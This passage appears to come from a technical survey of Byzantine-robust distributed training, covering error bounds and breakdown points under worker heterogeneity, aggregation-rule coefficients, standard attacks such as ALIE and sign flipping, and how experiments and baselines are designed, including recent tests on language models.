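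Their upper bound has the same order. For smooth non-convex losses, if workers send momentum and the server's rule has a squared error of order δρ², as Krum and the geometric median do after bucketing, the average squared gradient norm falls to order δG² as training continues. With B = 0, the dependence on δ and G is therefore known up to constants.

### Why G alone is not enough

With B = 0, the root-mean-square distance between the honest workers' gradients and their average must be at most G at every value of the parameters. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) show in *Robust Distributed Learning* that even least-squares regression can violate this condition. In their example, two honest workers each have one data point, and a model with parameter x predicts an output v from an input u as xu, with loss (xu − v)²/2.

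Worker 1 holds u = 1 and v = 0, so its gradient is x. Worker 2 holds u = 0 and v = 1. Its input is zero, so its loss does not depend on x and its gradient is 0. The average gradient is x/2 and the mean squared deviation is x²/4, so no finite G alone bounds it for every x. But it always equals the square of the average gradient, so the assumption holds with G = 0 and B = 1.

Allouah and colleagues also give values of G and B that work for a wide class of problems. Suppose that each honest worker's loss is convex with smoothness constant at most L_max, and that the average loss satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality, ‖∇Q‖² ≥ 2μ(Q − Q*), where Q* is its minimum. Every strongly convex loss satisfies this inequality. Then one can take

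G² = twice the mean squared length of the honest gradients at the optimum, and B² = 2L_max/μ − 1.

No valid G² can be less than half of this value, because the overall gradient, and with it the B term, is zero at the optimum. The formula can overestimate B². In the two-worker example, L_max = 1 and μ = 1/2, so the formula gives B² = 3, while the true value is 1.

### The breakdown point falls as B grows

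The example of the worker whose data contain no information about x also shows why B lowers the breakdown point. Suppose 50 of the 60 workers have such data and always send 0. Workers 1 to 5 have the loss 11μ(x − z)²/2, and workers 56 to 60 have the loss 11μ(x + z)²/2. Five of these ten workers are Byzantine, and the server can't tell which five.

If workers 1 to 5 are honest, the average honest loss is μ(x − z)²/2, with its minimum at z. Otherwise the minimum is at −z. The average honest gradient in the first case is μ(x − z), and the mean squared deviation is

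(5/55) · 121μ²(x − z)² − μ²(x − z)² = 10μ²(x − z)².

The assumption therefore holds with G = 0 and B² = 10 for every z, and the server's error is unbounded. In effect, the classical breakdown point of one half applies to the ten workers that have any information about x. In general, if f of the n − f honest workers are informative, then B² = (n − 2f)/f, or equivalently f/n = 1/(2 + B²).

Allouah and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a bounded error once δ reaches 1/(2 + B²). Below that point, they prove that the gap between the final loss and the best possible loss is at least

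(1/(8μ)) · f/(n − (2 + B²)f) · G²

in the worst case. For the squared gradient norm, the factor in front is 1/4.

Their proof gives the uninformative workers a weak curvature instead of none. In the running example with B² = 5, workers 6 to 55 have curvature μ/2 and their minimum at 0, while the two groups of five have curvature 6μ. In the published proof, one group of five has its minimum at z and the other at 0. Moving the second minimum from 0 to −z doubles the distance between the two honest optima and so quadruples the bound. With z = 0.82G/μ, the honest optimum is then at either +0.447G/μ or −0.447G/μ, and the best answer, x = 0, has a squared gradient of 0.2G². There, the honest gradients' mean squared deviation is 2G², the maximum the assumption allows (G² + 5 × 0.2G²).

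The constant 1/4 therefore becomes 1, and the floor on the squared gradient norm is

f/(n − (2 + B²)f) · G².

For B² = 5 this is 5/(60 − 35) = 0.2G², twice the floor without B. The table shows how quickly it grows.

| B² | Breakdown point | Most Byzantine workers possible out of 60 | Floor with 5 Byzantine workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 29 | 0.10G² |
| 2 | 1/4 | 14 | 0.125G² |
| 5 | 1/7 | 8 | 0.20G² |
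| 8 | 1/10 | 5 | 0.50G² |
| 10 | 1/12 | 4 | unbounded |

Allouah and colleagues also looked for the lower breakdown point in practice. They trained a logistic regression on MNIST with ten honest workers, each holding images of a single digit, and between one and nine Byzantine workers that flipped the signs of their gradients. The server used nearest-neighbour mixing followed by one of four rules, and all four failed once the Byzantine fraction exceeded a quarter, the breakdown point for B² = 2. But this does not show that every method must fail there. Mixing also raises κ for some rules, so these methods may have failed before the theoretical limit.

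Karimireddy and colleagues remark that a limit on B need not be a real restriction, because one can lower B² and raise G² as long as the parameters stay in a bounded region. At the breakdown point this does not help. Suppose that five of 60 workers are Byzantine, that B² = 10 and G = 0, and that the norm of the overall gradient never exceeds M in the region. The same problem satisfies the assumption with B = 0 and G² = 10M². The floor on the squared gradient norm is then 0.1 × 10M² = M², but the squared norm is already at most M² everywhere in the region.

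### A method that reaches the floor

Plain gradient descent with a robust rule is enough when gradients are exact. The server combines the gradients using a rule with robustness coefficient κ and takes a step of size 1/L. Allouah and colleagues' analysis has three steps.

1. For an L-smooth loss, a step that uses an estimate R instead of the true gradient ∇Q lowers the loss by at least (‖∇Q‖² − ‖R − ∇Q‖²)/(2L).
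2. By the definition of κ, ‖R − ∇Q‖² is at most κ(G² + B²‖∇Q‖²).
3. The loss therefore falls whenever (1 − κB²)‖∇Q‖² is larger than κG².

If κB² < 1, the average squared gradient norm over T rounds is at most

κG²/(1 − κB²) + 2LΔ/((1 − κB²)T),

where Δ is the initial loss gap. Putting in the smallest possible coefficient, κ = f/(n − 2f), turns the first term into f/(n − (2 + B²)f) · G² and the condition κB² < 1 into δ < 1/(2 + B²). For B² = 5 and κ = 0.1, the first term is 0.1/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2G², the same as the floor.

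As shown earlier, the trimmed mean's coefficient is exactly f/(n − 2f). Gradient descent with a trimmed mean therefore matches the lower bound, including its constant, and works for every corrupted fraction below 1/(2 + B²). Allouah and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they knew of no rule with so small a coefficient, and concluded that existing rules, after mixing, reach the right order of error but have a lower breakdown point.

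This method may not be the fastest. The factor 1 − κB² in the second term doubles the number of rounds needed at B² = 5 and multiplies it by ten at B² = 9. With L = Δ = 1 and B² = 5, that term drops to 0.01 after 400 rounds. Whether Byzantine workers can force such a slowdown on every method is an open question.

The floor disappears when G = 0. This happens when a model has enough parameters to fit every honest worker's data, because all the honest gradients are then zero at a shared optimum. As training approaches that optimum, the honest gradients draw together, which limits how far Byzantine workers can shift the aggregate. Karimireddy and colleagues proved convergence to a point with zero gradient in this case, even with batch noise, but their condition is much stricter than κB² < 1. Translated to a trimmed mean in the running example, it requires B² below about 1/3, whereas exact gradients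 allow any B² below 10. The aggregation rule's error must also shrink as the honest gradients converge, which does not happen when clipping uses a fixed radius.

### Rules with a larger coefficient

The floor f/(n − (2 + B²)f) · G² applies to every method, but it is higher for a server that uses the median or Krum. Shi and colleagues prove that, for B = 0, no method in their class can guarantee a squared gradient norm below order κG² when the opponent picks the worst aggregation rule with coefficient κ. Differences in workers' data can produce a rule's worst input in every round, whereas batch noise rarely does.

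The earlier worst input for the coordinate-wise median, in which 29 workers send one value and 31 send another, can also occur in training. Suppose 29 honest workers have the loss μx²/2, the other 26 have μx²/2 − ax, and the five Byzantine workers copy one of the 26, an attack that Karimireddy and colleagues call "mimic". The median is then always μx − a, and gradient descent settles at x = a/μ. The median has κ = 1.12, and the squared gradient at that point is 1.12G², eleven times the minimum. Krum and the geometric median do no better.

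The argument covers any rule whose output shifts by v when a constant vector v is added to all its inputs. One gives the workers losses whose gradients at every x equal the rule's worst input shifted by μx. Gradient descent then stops where the honest squared gradient is κG², where κ is the rule's exact coefficient. Shi and colleagues' bound therefore applies to these rules themselves, not just to artificial variants of them.

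When B is positive, using the median can prevent any progress. Suppose that 26 honest workers have a loss that does not depend on x, 29 honest workers have the loss μx²/2, and the five Byzantine workers send 0. Then 31 of the 60 values the server receives are 0, so the median is 0 and the parameters never move from their starting point. This example has G = 0 and B² = 26/29 ≈ 0.9, while the trimmed mean tolerates any B² below 10.

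The table applies the formula κG²/(1 − κB²) to the running example. The figures for the trimmed mean and the coordinate-wise median use exact coefficients. The figures for the other rules use published upper bounds, so those rules may do better than shown.

| Rule | κ | Limit on B² | Error at B² = 0 | Error at B² = 0.5 | Error at B² = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 0.10 | 10 | 0.10G² | 0.11G² | 0.20G² |
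| Trimmed mean after mixing | 0.80 | 1.25 | 0.80G² | 1.3G² | no guarantee |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.12 | 0.90 | 1.12G² | 2.5G² | no guarantee |
| Geometric median | 4.84 | 0.21 | 4.84G² | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| Krum | 6.6 | 0.15 | 6.6G² | no guarantee | no guarantee |

Shi and colleagues' methods reach order κG² for non-convex losses, but with a large constant. The simplest guarantees a squared gradient of at most 210κG², or 21G² with a trimmed mean. For strongly convex losses, their guarantee on the squared gradient has an extra factor of L/μ. This factor comes from their accelerated methods rather than the lower bound, since ordinary gradient descent with exact gradients reaches κG² without it. Nobody has yet shown that one method can have both the accelerated rate and the smaller error.

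### A harmful rule that moves the optimum

Ruan and colleagues extend the worst-rule bound to B > 0. They prove that robust SGD, with or without momentum, cannot guarantee a squared gradient norm below order

κG²/(1 − κB²)

when the opponent picks the worst rule with coefficient κ. Their proof needs only two honest workers and no Byzantine ones. The workers' losses are (μ + h)x²/2 + cx and (μ − h)x²/2 − cx, for constants h and c.

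1. The average loss is μx²/2, with its minimum at 0. The two gradients lie hx + c above and below the average gradient, so their mean squared spread is (hx + c)².
2. The rule returns the average gradient minus √κ·(hx + c). Its squared distance from the average is exactly κ times the spread, which the definition of κ permits.
3. The output is (μ − √κ·h)x − √κ·c. This is the exact gradient of another loss, (μ − √κ·h)x²/2 − √κ·cx.
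4. Gradient descent minimises that loss instead of the real one, so it settles at √κ·c/(μ − √κ·h).

Momentum does not change this result. Each worker's running average differs from the honest average by plus or minus a weighted mean of past values of hx + c. The aggregation rule can subtract √κ times that weighted mean, in which case the server runs gradient descent with momentum on the same displaced loss.

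The constants must satisfy (hx + c)² ≤ G² + B²μ²x² for every x. Ruan and colleagues choose h = (√3/2)Bμ and c = G/2, which keeps the final squared gradient below about 14κG² even as κB² approaches 1, so the printed proof does not establish the growth stated in the theorem. Choosing h = √κ·B²μ and c = √(1 − κB²)·G repairs the proof and gives exactly κG²/(1 − κB²). For κ = 0.1, B² = 5 and μ = G = 1, training then settles at x = 0.447 with a squared gradient of 0.2, compared with 0.17 under the published constants.

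Because the example has no Byzantine workers, the rule must satisfy the definition of κ for only one honest set. With five Byzantine workers in 60, it must satisfy it for all 5.5 million possible honest sets, which excludes some harmful rules. The bound still holds for the trimmed mean, the medians and Krum, because scaling or shifting their inputs scales or shifts their output in the same way. One can give the workers losses whose gradients keep the pattern of the rule's worst input at every x, with a spread that grows in the same way as hx + c.

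Ruan and colleagues (2026) describe their bound as stronger than that of Allouah and colleagues (2023) when κ is much larger than f/(n − 2f). But the 2023 bound holds for every method, while a server with a large κ can lower the 2026 bound by switching to the trimmed mean.

### Adding batch noise

If workers compute their gradients on random batches, the honest vectors differ because of both data and noise. Ruan and colleagues prove that, without momentum, the worst rule leaves a second error of order

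κσ²/(1 − κB²).

A version of their argument with many honest workers shows where this comes from. Let G = 0, let the average loss be μx²/2, and let the workers' true gradients differ by as much as B allows. The mean squared spread of the noisy gradients is close to σ² + B²μ²x² in every round. The harmful rule subtracts √κ times the square root of this spread from the average, so training settles where

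μx = √κ · √(σ² + B²μ²x²).

Solving for the squared gradient gives μ²x² = κσ²/(1 − κB²). The published proof uses two workers whose noise is +σ or −σ with equal probability. This noise widens the spread only when the two signs differ, and the resulting error does not exceed κσ², even when κB² is close to 1.

The upper bound for robust SGD without momentum has the same form. With small steps and many rounds, the bound on the average squared gradient norm approaches κ(G² + σ²)/(1 − κB²), which is 0.4 for κ = 0.1, B² = 5 and G = σ = 1. If σ² is the variance of one example's gradient, a batch of 100 examples reduces the noise term from 1 to 0.01 and the bound to 0.202. The proof holds for any κB² below 1, provided the steps are small enough.

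Momentum averages each worker's gradients over time, which removes the noise part without large batches, but the guarantee covers far fewer problems. Ruan and colleagues' proof requires κB² < 1/56. For a trimmed mean with κ = 0.1, B² must be below 0.18. At B² = 5, κ must be below 1/280, which takes more than 1,410 workers when five are Byzantine. Even at B = 0, the proved floor is 56κG², or 5.6G² in the running example, compared with the 0.1G² that exact gradients allow. These constants probably reflect the proof more than the method, since the steps that produce them are loose, but there is still no momentum guarantee for κB² between 1/56 and 1.

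For a rule whose κ exceeds f/(n − 2f), it is also unclear how much a better method could improve the result without changing the rule. Shi and colleagues' bound covers a broad class of methods, but only for B = 0. Ruan and colleagues allow B > 0 but cover only SGD with and without momentum, and they leave the extension to other robust methods for future work.

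## Testing a rule by experiment

In a simulated attack, the tester knows which workers are honest and can measure the quantities in the bounds directly. The quickest check needs only one round and no training. It divides the squared distance between the rule's output and the honest average by the honest vectors' mean squared distance from that average. By the definition of κ, this ratio cannot exceed the rule's exact coefficient, whatever the noise or the attack. For a trimmed mean with 5 Byzantine workers out of 60, a ratio above 0.1 means that the code is wrong or more than five workers are Byzantine. For the coordinate-wise median, the limit is 1.12. The published bounds are too loose for this check, since a faulty median with a ratio of 3 would still satisfy the published bound of 4.84.

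Two inputs from earlier make good test cases. Fifty honest zeros, five honest values at +1 and five Byzantine values at −1 should give the trimmed mean a ratio of exactly 0.1. Twenty-nine honest zeros, 26 honest values at +1 and five Byzantine values at +1 should give the median a ratio of 1.12. Ratios in ordinary training are rarely that high. With Gaussian noise and very many workers, the worst attack on the trimmed mean produces a ratio of only about 0.03.

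### Baselines and controls

Finding out whether small errors add up over thousands of rounds requires full training runs. In a useful set of runs for the running example, every run starts from the same parameters, and each honest worker gets the same random batches in every run.

| Run | Compare with | What a gap indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the 55 honest workers | (baseline) | |
| Robust rule, no attackers | Plain average of the same workers | The cost of the rule itself |
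| Robust rule, 5 attackers | Baseline | The total error under that attack |
| Plain average, 5 attackers | Baseline | The strength of the attack |

The last run is easy to forget. If the plain average also survives, the attack was too weak to test anything.

Some extra error is normal even without attackers, because guarding against bad workers raises the error floor. A gap may also come from unfinished training. More rounds with smaller steps will shrink that kind of gap but not an error floor.

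In a real system, when a worker turns Byzantine, its honest data is lost too. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, measured the effect of the missing data separately from that of the attack in 54,214 training runs on three medical datasets, each split among four to six hospitals. Each attacked run had a control in which the attacking hospital was absent and the others processed identical batches. When the largest hospital attacked in the skin-lesion dataset, rules that count each hospital equally lost 7.5 to 10.4 percentage points of accuracy from the missing data and 2.3 to 3.8 from the attack. In the heart-disease dataset, the missing data lowered accuracy by 15 to 19 points, and the attack changed it by less than 3 points in either direction.

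The same experiments show why the tester should check the actual value of δ. One of the six hospitals held 53.4% of the skin-lesion images. If the server weights workers by how much data they hold, a weighted median always returns that hospital's vector. If that hospital becomes Byzantine, the corrupted fraction is above one half, even though only one worker in six is corrupted.

### Sweeps of δ, batch size and data

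Changing one quantity at a time helps to identify which term of a bound causes a gap.

- **Corrupted fraction.** Going from one bad worker to five should raise the squared error of a single average about 25-fold if the noise is Gaussian, and about fivefold if it is as heavy-tailed as bounded variance allows. This holds only if the attacker uses its best attack at each δ.
- **Batch size.** For SGD without momentum, with B = 0, the bound on the squared gradient norm approaches κ(G² + σ²/m) for batches of m examples. With κ = 0.1, σ² = 1 and G² = 0.2, that is 0.12 for single examples, 0.03 for batches of ten and 0.021 for batches of 100. The part that stops falling is due to differences in data.
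- **Data heterogeneity.** Most papers divide each class among the workers in random shares drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter α. At α = 10 the workers hold similar mixtures, and at α = 0.1 most of a class goes to a few workers.

The parameter α does not appear in any bound, so the tester has to measure G and B. One way is to compute the honest workers' full gradients at several points during training and plot their mean squared deviation against the squared norm of their average. For a straight line that lies above all the points, the intercept is G² and the slope is B². If κB² exceeds 1, the guarantee for gradient descent with that rule does not apply.

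### A problem with a known answer

Ruan and colleagues began with a synthetic problem, on which the bound gives the exact answer. Twenty honest workers share one parameter x. Seven have the loss x²/2 + cx, seven have x²/2 − cx, and six have (1 + h)x²/2. They set c and h so that, at every x, the gradients' mean squared deviation equals G² plus B² times the squared average gradient. The server uses a harmful rule of the kind in their lower-bound proof.

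Training should settle where the squared gradient equals κG²/(1 − κB²). For G = 1 that gives these values:

| κ | B² = 0 | B² = 1 | B² = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.053 | 0.056 |
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.111 | 0.125 |
| 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.250 | 0.333 |

Ruan and colleagues tested the same three values of κ and found that the final error rose with both κ and B², with and without momentum. Their settings cannot show the error becoming unbounded, because with seven workers in each of the first two groups the construction works only for B² below 14/6, or 2.33, while at κ = 0.2 the breakdown comes at B² = 5. Nine workers in each of these groups would allow any B² below 9.

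The rule in this problem is artificial. The three groups of losses from the earlier lower bound for workers with different data can be used to test a real rule in the same way. On these losses, a correct trimmed mean settles at x = 0, where the squared gradient of the honest loss is 0.1G².

### Standard attacks

Most papers use the same few attacks. *ByzFL* (2025), an open software library, includes the four in the table below. The last column shows how each attack affects a plain average in the running example when all workers hold similar data, ignoring noise.

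| Attack | What a Byzantine worker sends | Plain average, 5 of 60 bad |
|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | A gradient computed on wrong labels, such as 9 − y for digit y | Depends on the model |
| Sign flipping | The negative of its own gradient | Right direction, 0.83 of the length |
| Inner product manipulation | −ε times the honest average | Right direction, 0.875 of the length at ε = 0.5 |
| A Little Is Enough (ALIE) | The honest average, shifted by z standard deviations in each coordinate | Shifted by z/12 standard deviations |

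With five attackers, sign flipping only slows training with a plain average. Inner product manipulation, which some papers call Fall of Empires, reverses the plain average only if ε exceeds 11, and vectors that long are easy to spot. Both attacks are more dangerous to a rule that selects or discards vectors.

In ALIE, the attackers send values z standard deviations from the honest mean, a shift small enough to be hidden by the honest noise. The standard formula chooses z so that the attackers and the honest workers whose values lie even further out together form a majority. With five attackers among 60 workers, this takes 26 of the 55 honest workers, and z is only 0.07. With very many workers and the same proportion of attackers, this shift moves the median by 0.07 standard deviations, compared with 0.114 for the worst attack, and the trimmed mean by 0.007, compared with 0.18. An experiment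 with ALIE therefore tests the trimmed mean against less than a twentieth of the worst possible shift.

With very few workers the formula fails altogether. Malkani found that it gives z = 0 for one attacker among four or six hospitals, so the attacker sends the exact average. Malkani excluded those runs and added a version with z fixed at 1.

Papers can use the same name for different attacks, so the name is not enough to reproduce an attack. In the mimic attack described earlier, Byzantine workers copy one honest worker. In *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues, 2026), Byzantine workers in the mimic attack behave honestly for 50 rounds and then send −2 times the honest average.

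Extremely large vectors are also worth trying because they can expose numerical failures. Karimireddy and colleagues tested SafeguardSGD with ten workers, four of which sent random vectors with a standard deviation of 10⁸ in a single round. SafeguardSGD uses earlier rounds to choose which workers to include, so it applied the bad vectors once before removing those four workers, and training never recovered. Centred clipping was unaffected in the same test.

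### Failure without an attacker

Karimireddy and colleagues also trained a model on their earlier example of unbalanced classes, in which each class is half as large as the one before. They built the dataset from the MNIST digits, shuffled it and split it evenly among 16 honest workers, which computed each gradient from a single image.

The coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum stopped at about 75% accuracy. The two largest classes make up 75% of both the training data and the test set, so a model that recognises those two digits and gets the other eight wrong would also reach 75%. On a balanced test set, it would score 20%. Testers should therefore report accuracy for each class.

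Centred clipping and the trimmed mean had no such ceiling. The result for the trimmed mean may be less informative than it looks, because the paper's default settings trim in proportion to the number of Byzantine workers. With no Byzantine workers, the trimmed mean would then be the plain average. An attack-free run should keep the setting the server would use in practice, as Malkani did.

### Separating noise from differences in data

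Ruan and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST with 17 workers and four aggregation rules, each with and without momentum. The baseline, SGD with momentum, averaged only the honest workers. The first two runs had no attackers.

When workers had very different data (α = 0.1) and used batches of 64, momentum made almost no difference, and every rule stayed noticeably behind the baseline. When their data were similar (α = 10) and they used batches of one, momentum took the rules from much worse than the baseline to about as good. Their theorems predict this pattern.

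The next experiment gave the workers very different data and batches of one, and made four of the 17 workers Byzantine. Momentum always helped under label flipping, sign flipping and ALIE, but it never closed the gap to the baseline. The result was the same for a larger network, ResNet-20, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with α = 0.5 and batches of four.

These experiments agree with the theory on the direction of the effects, but they do not test the predicted size. The theorem for momentum requires κB² < 1/56. With four bad workers out of 17, κ is at least 4/9, so B² would have to be below about 0.04, which is unlikely when workers hold mostly different digits. The experiments also measured training loss and test accuracy, while the theorems for networks like these bound the squared gradient norm, so the bounds cannot be used to convert a gap in accuracy into a value of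 κG².

### Taking the worst result over several attacks

Allouah and colleagues tested nearest-neighbour mixing on MNIST with 17 workers, four of them Byzantine, and data that differed greatly between workers (α = 0.1). They ran five attacks with five random seeds each. The table gives each method's mean accuracy, in per cent, under the attack that was worst for it. Without attackers, the plain average reached 98.0%.

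| Rule | Alone | After bucketing | After mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
| Geometric median | 57.9 | 39.8 | 75.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 |

Krum alone classified the ten digits no better than chance. The choice of attack could reverse some of the rankings. Under ALIE, the geometric median alone reached 92.0% accuracy and its mixed version 81.3%, but under sign flipping the geometric median alone fell to 57.9% while the mixed version reached 86.3%.

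The figures for bucketing are identical in the last two rows because pairing 17 workers gives nine groups, and a trimmed mean that drops the four highest and four lowest values keeps only the median.

Mixing raised the trimmed mean's worst accuracy from 27.5% to 79.0%, even though the trimmed mean alone has an optimal coefficient. With four bad workers out of 17, its κ is 0.44 alone, while the bound for the mixed version is 3.6. Both figures are upper limits on the error, and the mixed version evidently stayed far below its own. The data may also have been too varied for any guarantee, since at δ = 4/17 no method can guarantee a bounded error once B² reaches 2.25.

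On CIFAR-10, with two Byzantine workers out of 17 running the ALIE attack, mixing again did much better than bucketing. The coordinate-wise median after bucketing stayed at 10% accuracy, the same as guessing, even when the workers had similar data. Label flipping was a much weaker attack, and all the methods reached good accuracy under it.

Shi and colleagues used the same kind of score in a larger comparison of nine attacks, fourteen rules and three training methods. One of the rules, called "Ideal", is a reference. They sorted MNIST by digit and gave each honest worker one block to make the workers' data differ as much as possible. They trained logistic regression with ten workers, two of them Byzantine, and a convolutional network with 30, five of them Byzantine. Their accelerated method had the best worst-case accuracy with most rules in logistic regression. It also did best in most cases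 on the network, though ordinary momentum was competitive there.

All three methods used a step size of 0.1. An accelerated method accumulates past gradients, so the same step size can move its parameters further. The floor κG² is the same for all three methods, so some of the advantage of acceleration may come from faster progress within the 45 passes over the data. Running each method at its own best step size until it stopped improving would settle this.

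Both groups record the highest test accuracy a run reached at any point, so a run that peaks early and then collapses still scores well. A server under attack could not detect when to stop training. Malkani averages the last three evaluations instead, which is closer to what a user would get.

### Why surviving the attacks is not a guarantee

The lowest accuracy a rule reaches under five tested attacks is an upper bound on its worst-case accuracy, because an untested attack may do more damage. Adding attacks can only lower this figure or leave it unchanged.

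Attacks designed for one rule can be much stronger than general ones. For the brute-force rule SMEA, *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* searches numerically for the most extreme value that the rule will still select, and all the Byzantine workers send that value. In Ruan and colleagues' version of ALIE, the attackers try six shift sizes in every round and use the one that changes the output of the server's rule most. For any rule, a tester can search over directions and sizes for the vectors that maximise the ratio from the start of this section. The highest ratio found is a lower bound on the rule's κ.

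Tuning a defence against known attacks also inflates the results. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that the published tests of SafeguardSGD use different parameters for sign-flipping and label-flipping attacks. A real attacker can switch attacks after the server has chosen its parameters, so in a fair test the parameters are fixed before the attack is chosen.

### When the measured error is far below the bound

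An experiment can refute an upper bound but not a minimax lower bound. If the assumptions hold and a method's error exceeds its guarantee, then the theorem or the code is wrong. A small error on one problem does not contradict the lower bound, which concerns the hardest problem in the class.

Karimireddy and colleagues trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers and batches of 32, and compared five aggregation rules under label flipping, bit flipping, ALIE and inner product manipulation attacks. Without momentum, every rule lost a lot of accuracy under ALIE. Momentum generally helped, and centred clipping with momentum came very close to the accuracy of training without attackers.

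The main text gives the number of Byzantine workers as five, or 11 for inner product manipulation, while the appendix gives 11 throughout. The reported shift size for ALIE, z ≈ 1.06, matches 11 Byzantine workers, since five would give z = 0.25.

With 11 bad workers out of 25, no rule can have κ below 11/3 (about 3.7), so the worst-case squared error in a single round is at least that multiple of the honest spread. Momentum explains part of the good result. At β = 0.99, it reduces the noise variance in each honest message to about 0.005σ². Multiplying this by 3.7 gives about 0.018σ², which is less than the 0.07σ² sampling error in a plain average of 14 honest gradients.

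The attacks may also have been mild. Karimireddy and colleagues varied the clipping radius from 0.1 to 1,000 without momentum and found good accuracy throughout. If no vector lay more than 1,000 from the previous output, clipping at that radius changed nothing and the rule was the plain average. Its good accuracy would then be due to the attack and the problem rather than to clipping.

### Tests on language models

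In September 2025, *Go With The Flow*, a paper on decentralised training of large language models, described work on training them with Byzantine nodes as "non-existent". A few tests have appeared since, mostly on small models or in fine-tuning.

Bolatov and colleagues trained a small character-level GPT model and a network on MNIST, with the MNIST data split by label among 20 workers, three of them Byzantine. Their method divides the aggregated momentum by its length, so every step has a fixed size. They report that it was more robust than unnormalised momentum across several attacks and aggregation rules. Part of the gain may come from undoing the simplest effect of sign flipping, which is to shorten the aggregate.

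*Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (2026) uses a larger model, a version of Llama-3.2 with about 1.2 billion parameters. The tasks are sorting news articles into four topics and sorting questions and answers into ten. A pretrained model needs to learn little for these tasks, so good accuracy on them is weak evidence about training from scratch.

*Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* (Huang, Shao and Baluta, 2026) studied a different problem, but its experiments also test small hidden shifts. Some workers fine-tune on text with a statistical watermark that later reveals whether a model was trained on it, and they adjust their updates to stay close to what they expect honest updates to look like. The server tries to remove the watermark with RandEigen, a robust rule that filters updates after projecting them onto random low-dimensional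 subspaces. With a Qwen model, the watermark was still detectable when 3.3% of the data carried it (p = 0.018), and far more clearly at 13.3% (p = 5 × 10⁻¹¹). A shift that is small in every round but always points the same way can therefore pass a strong filter and accumulate in a language model. The watermark was designed not to harm the model, so the result does not show how much damage a hostile shift of the same size could do.

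Huang and colleagues chose RandEigen because they think that finding the largest variance over all the parameters takes too much computation for a language model, and that older filters therefore fall short of their guarantees. Computation is less of an obstacle with 60 workers, because the inner-product shortcut described earlier takes about four trillion multiplications for 1.2 billion parameters, which a modern GPU can do in seconds. The number of workers is a bigger obstacle, because the standard guarantee for filtering requires many more workers than any such test has used.
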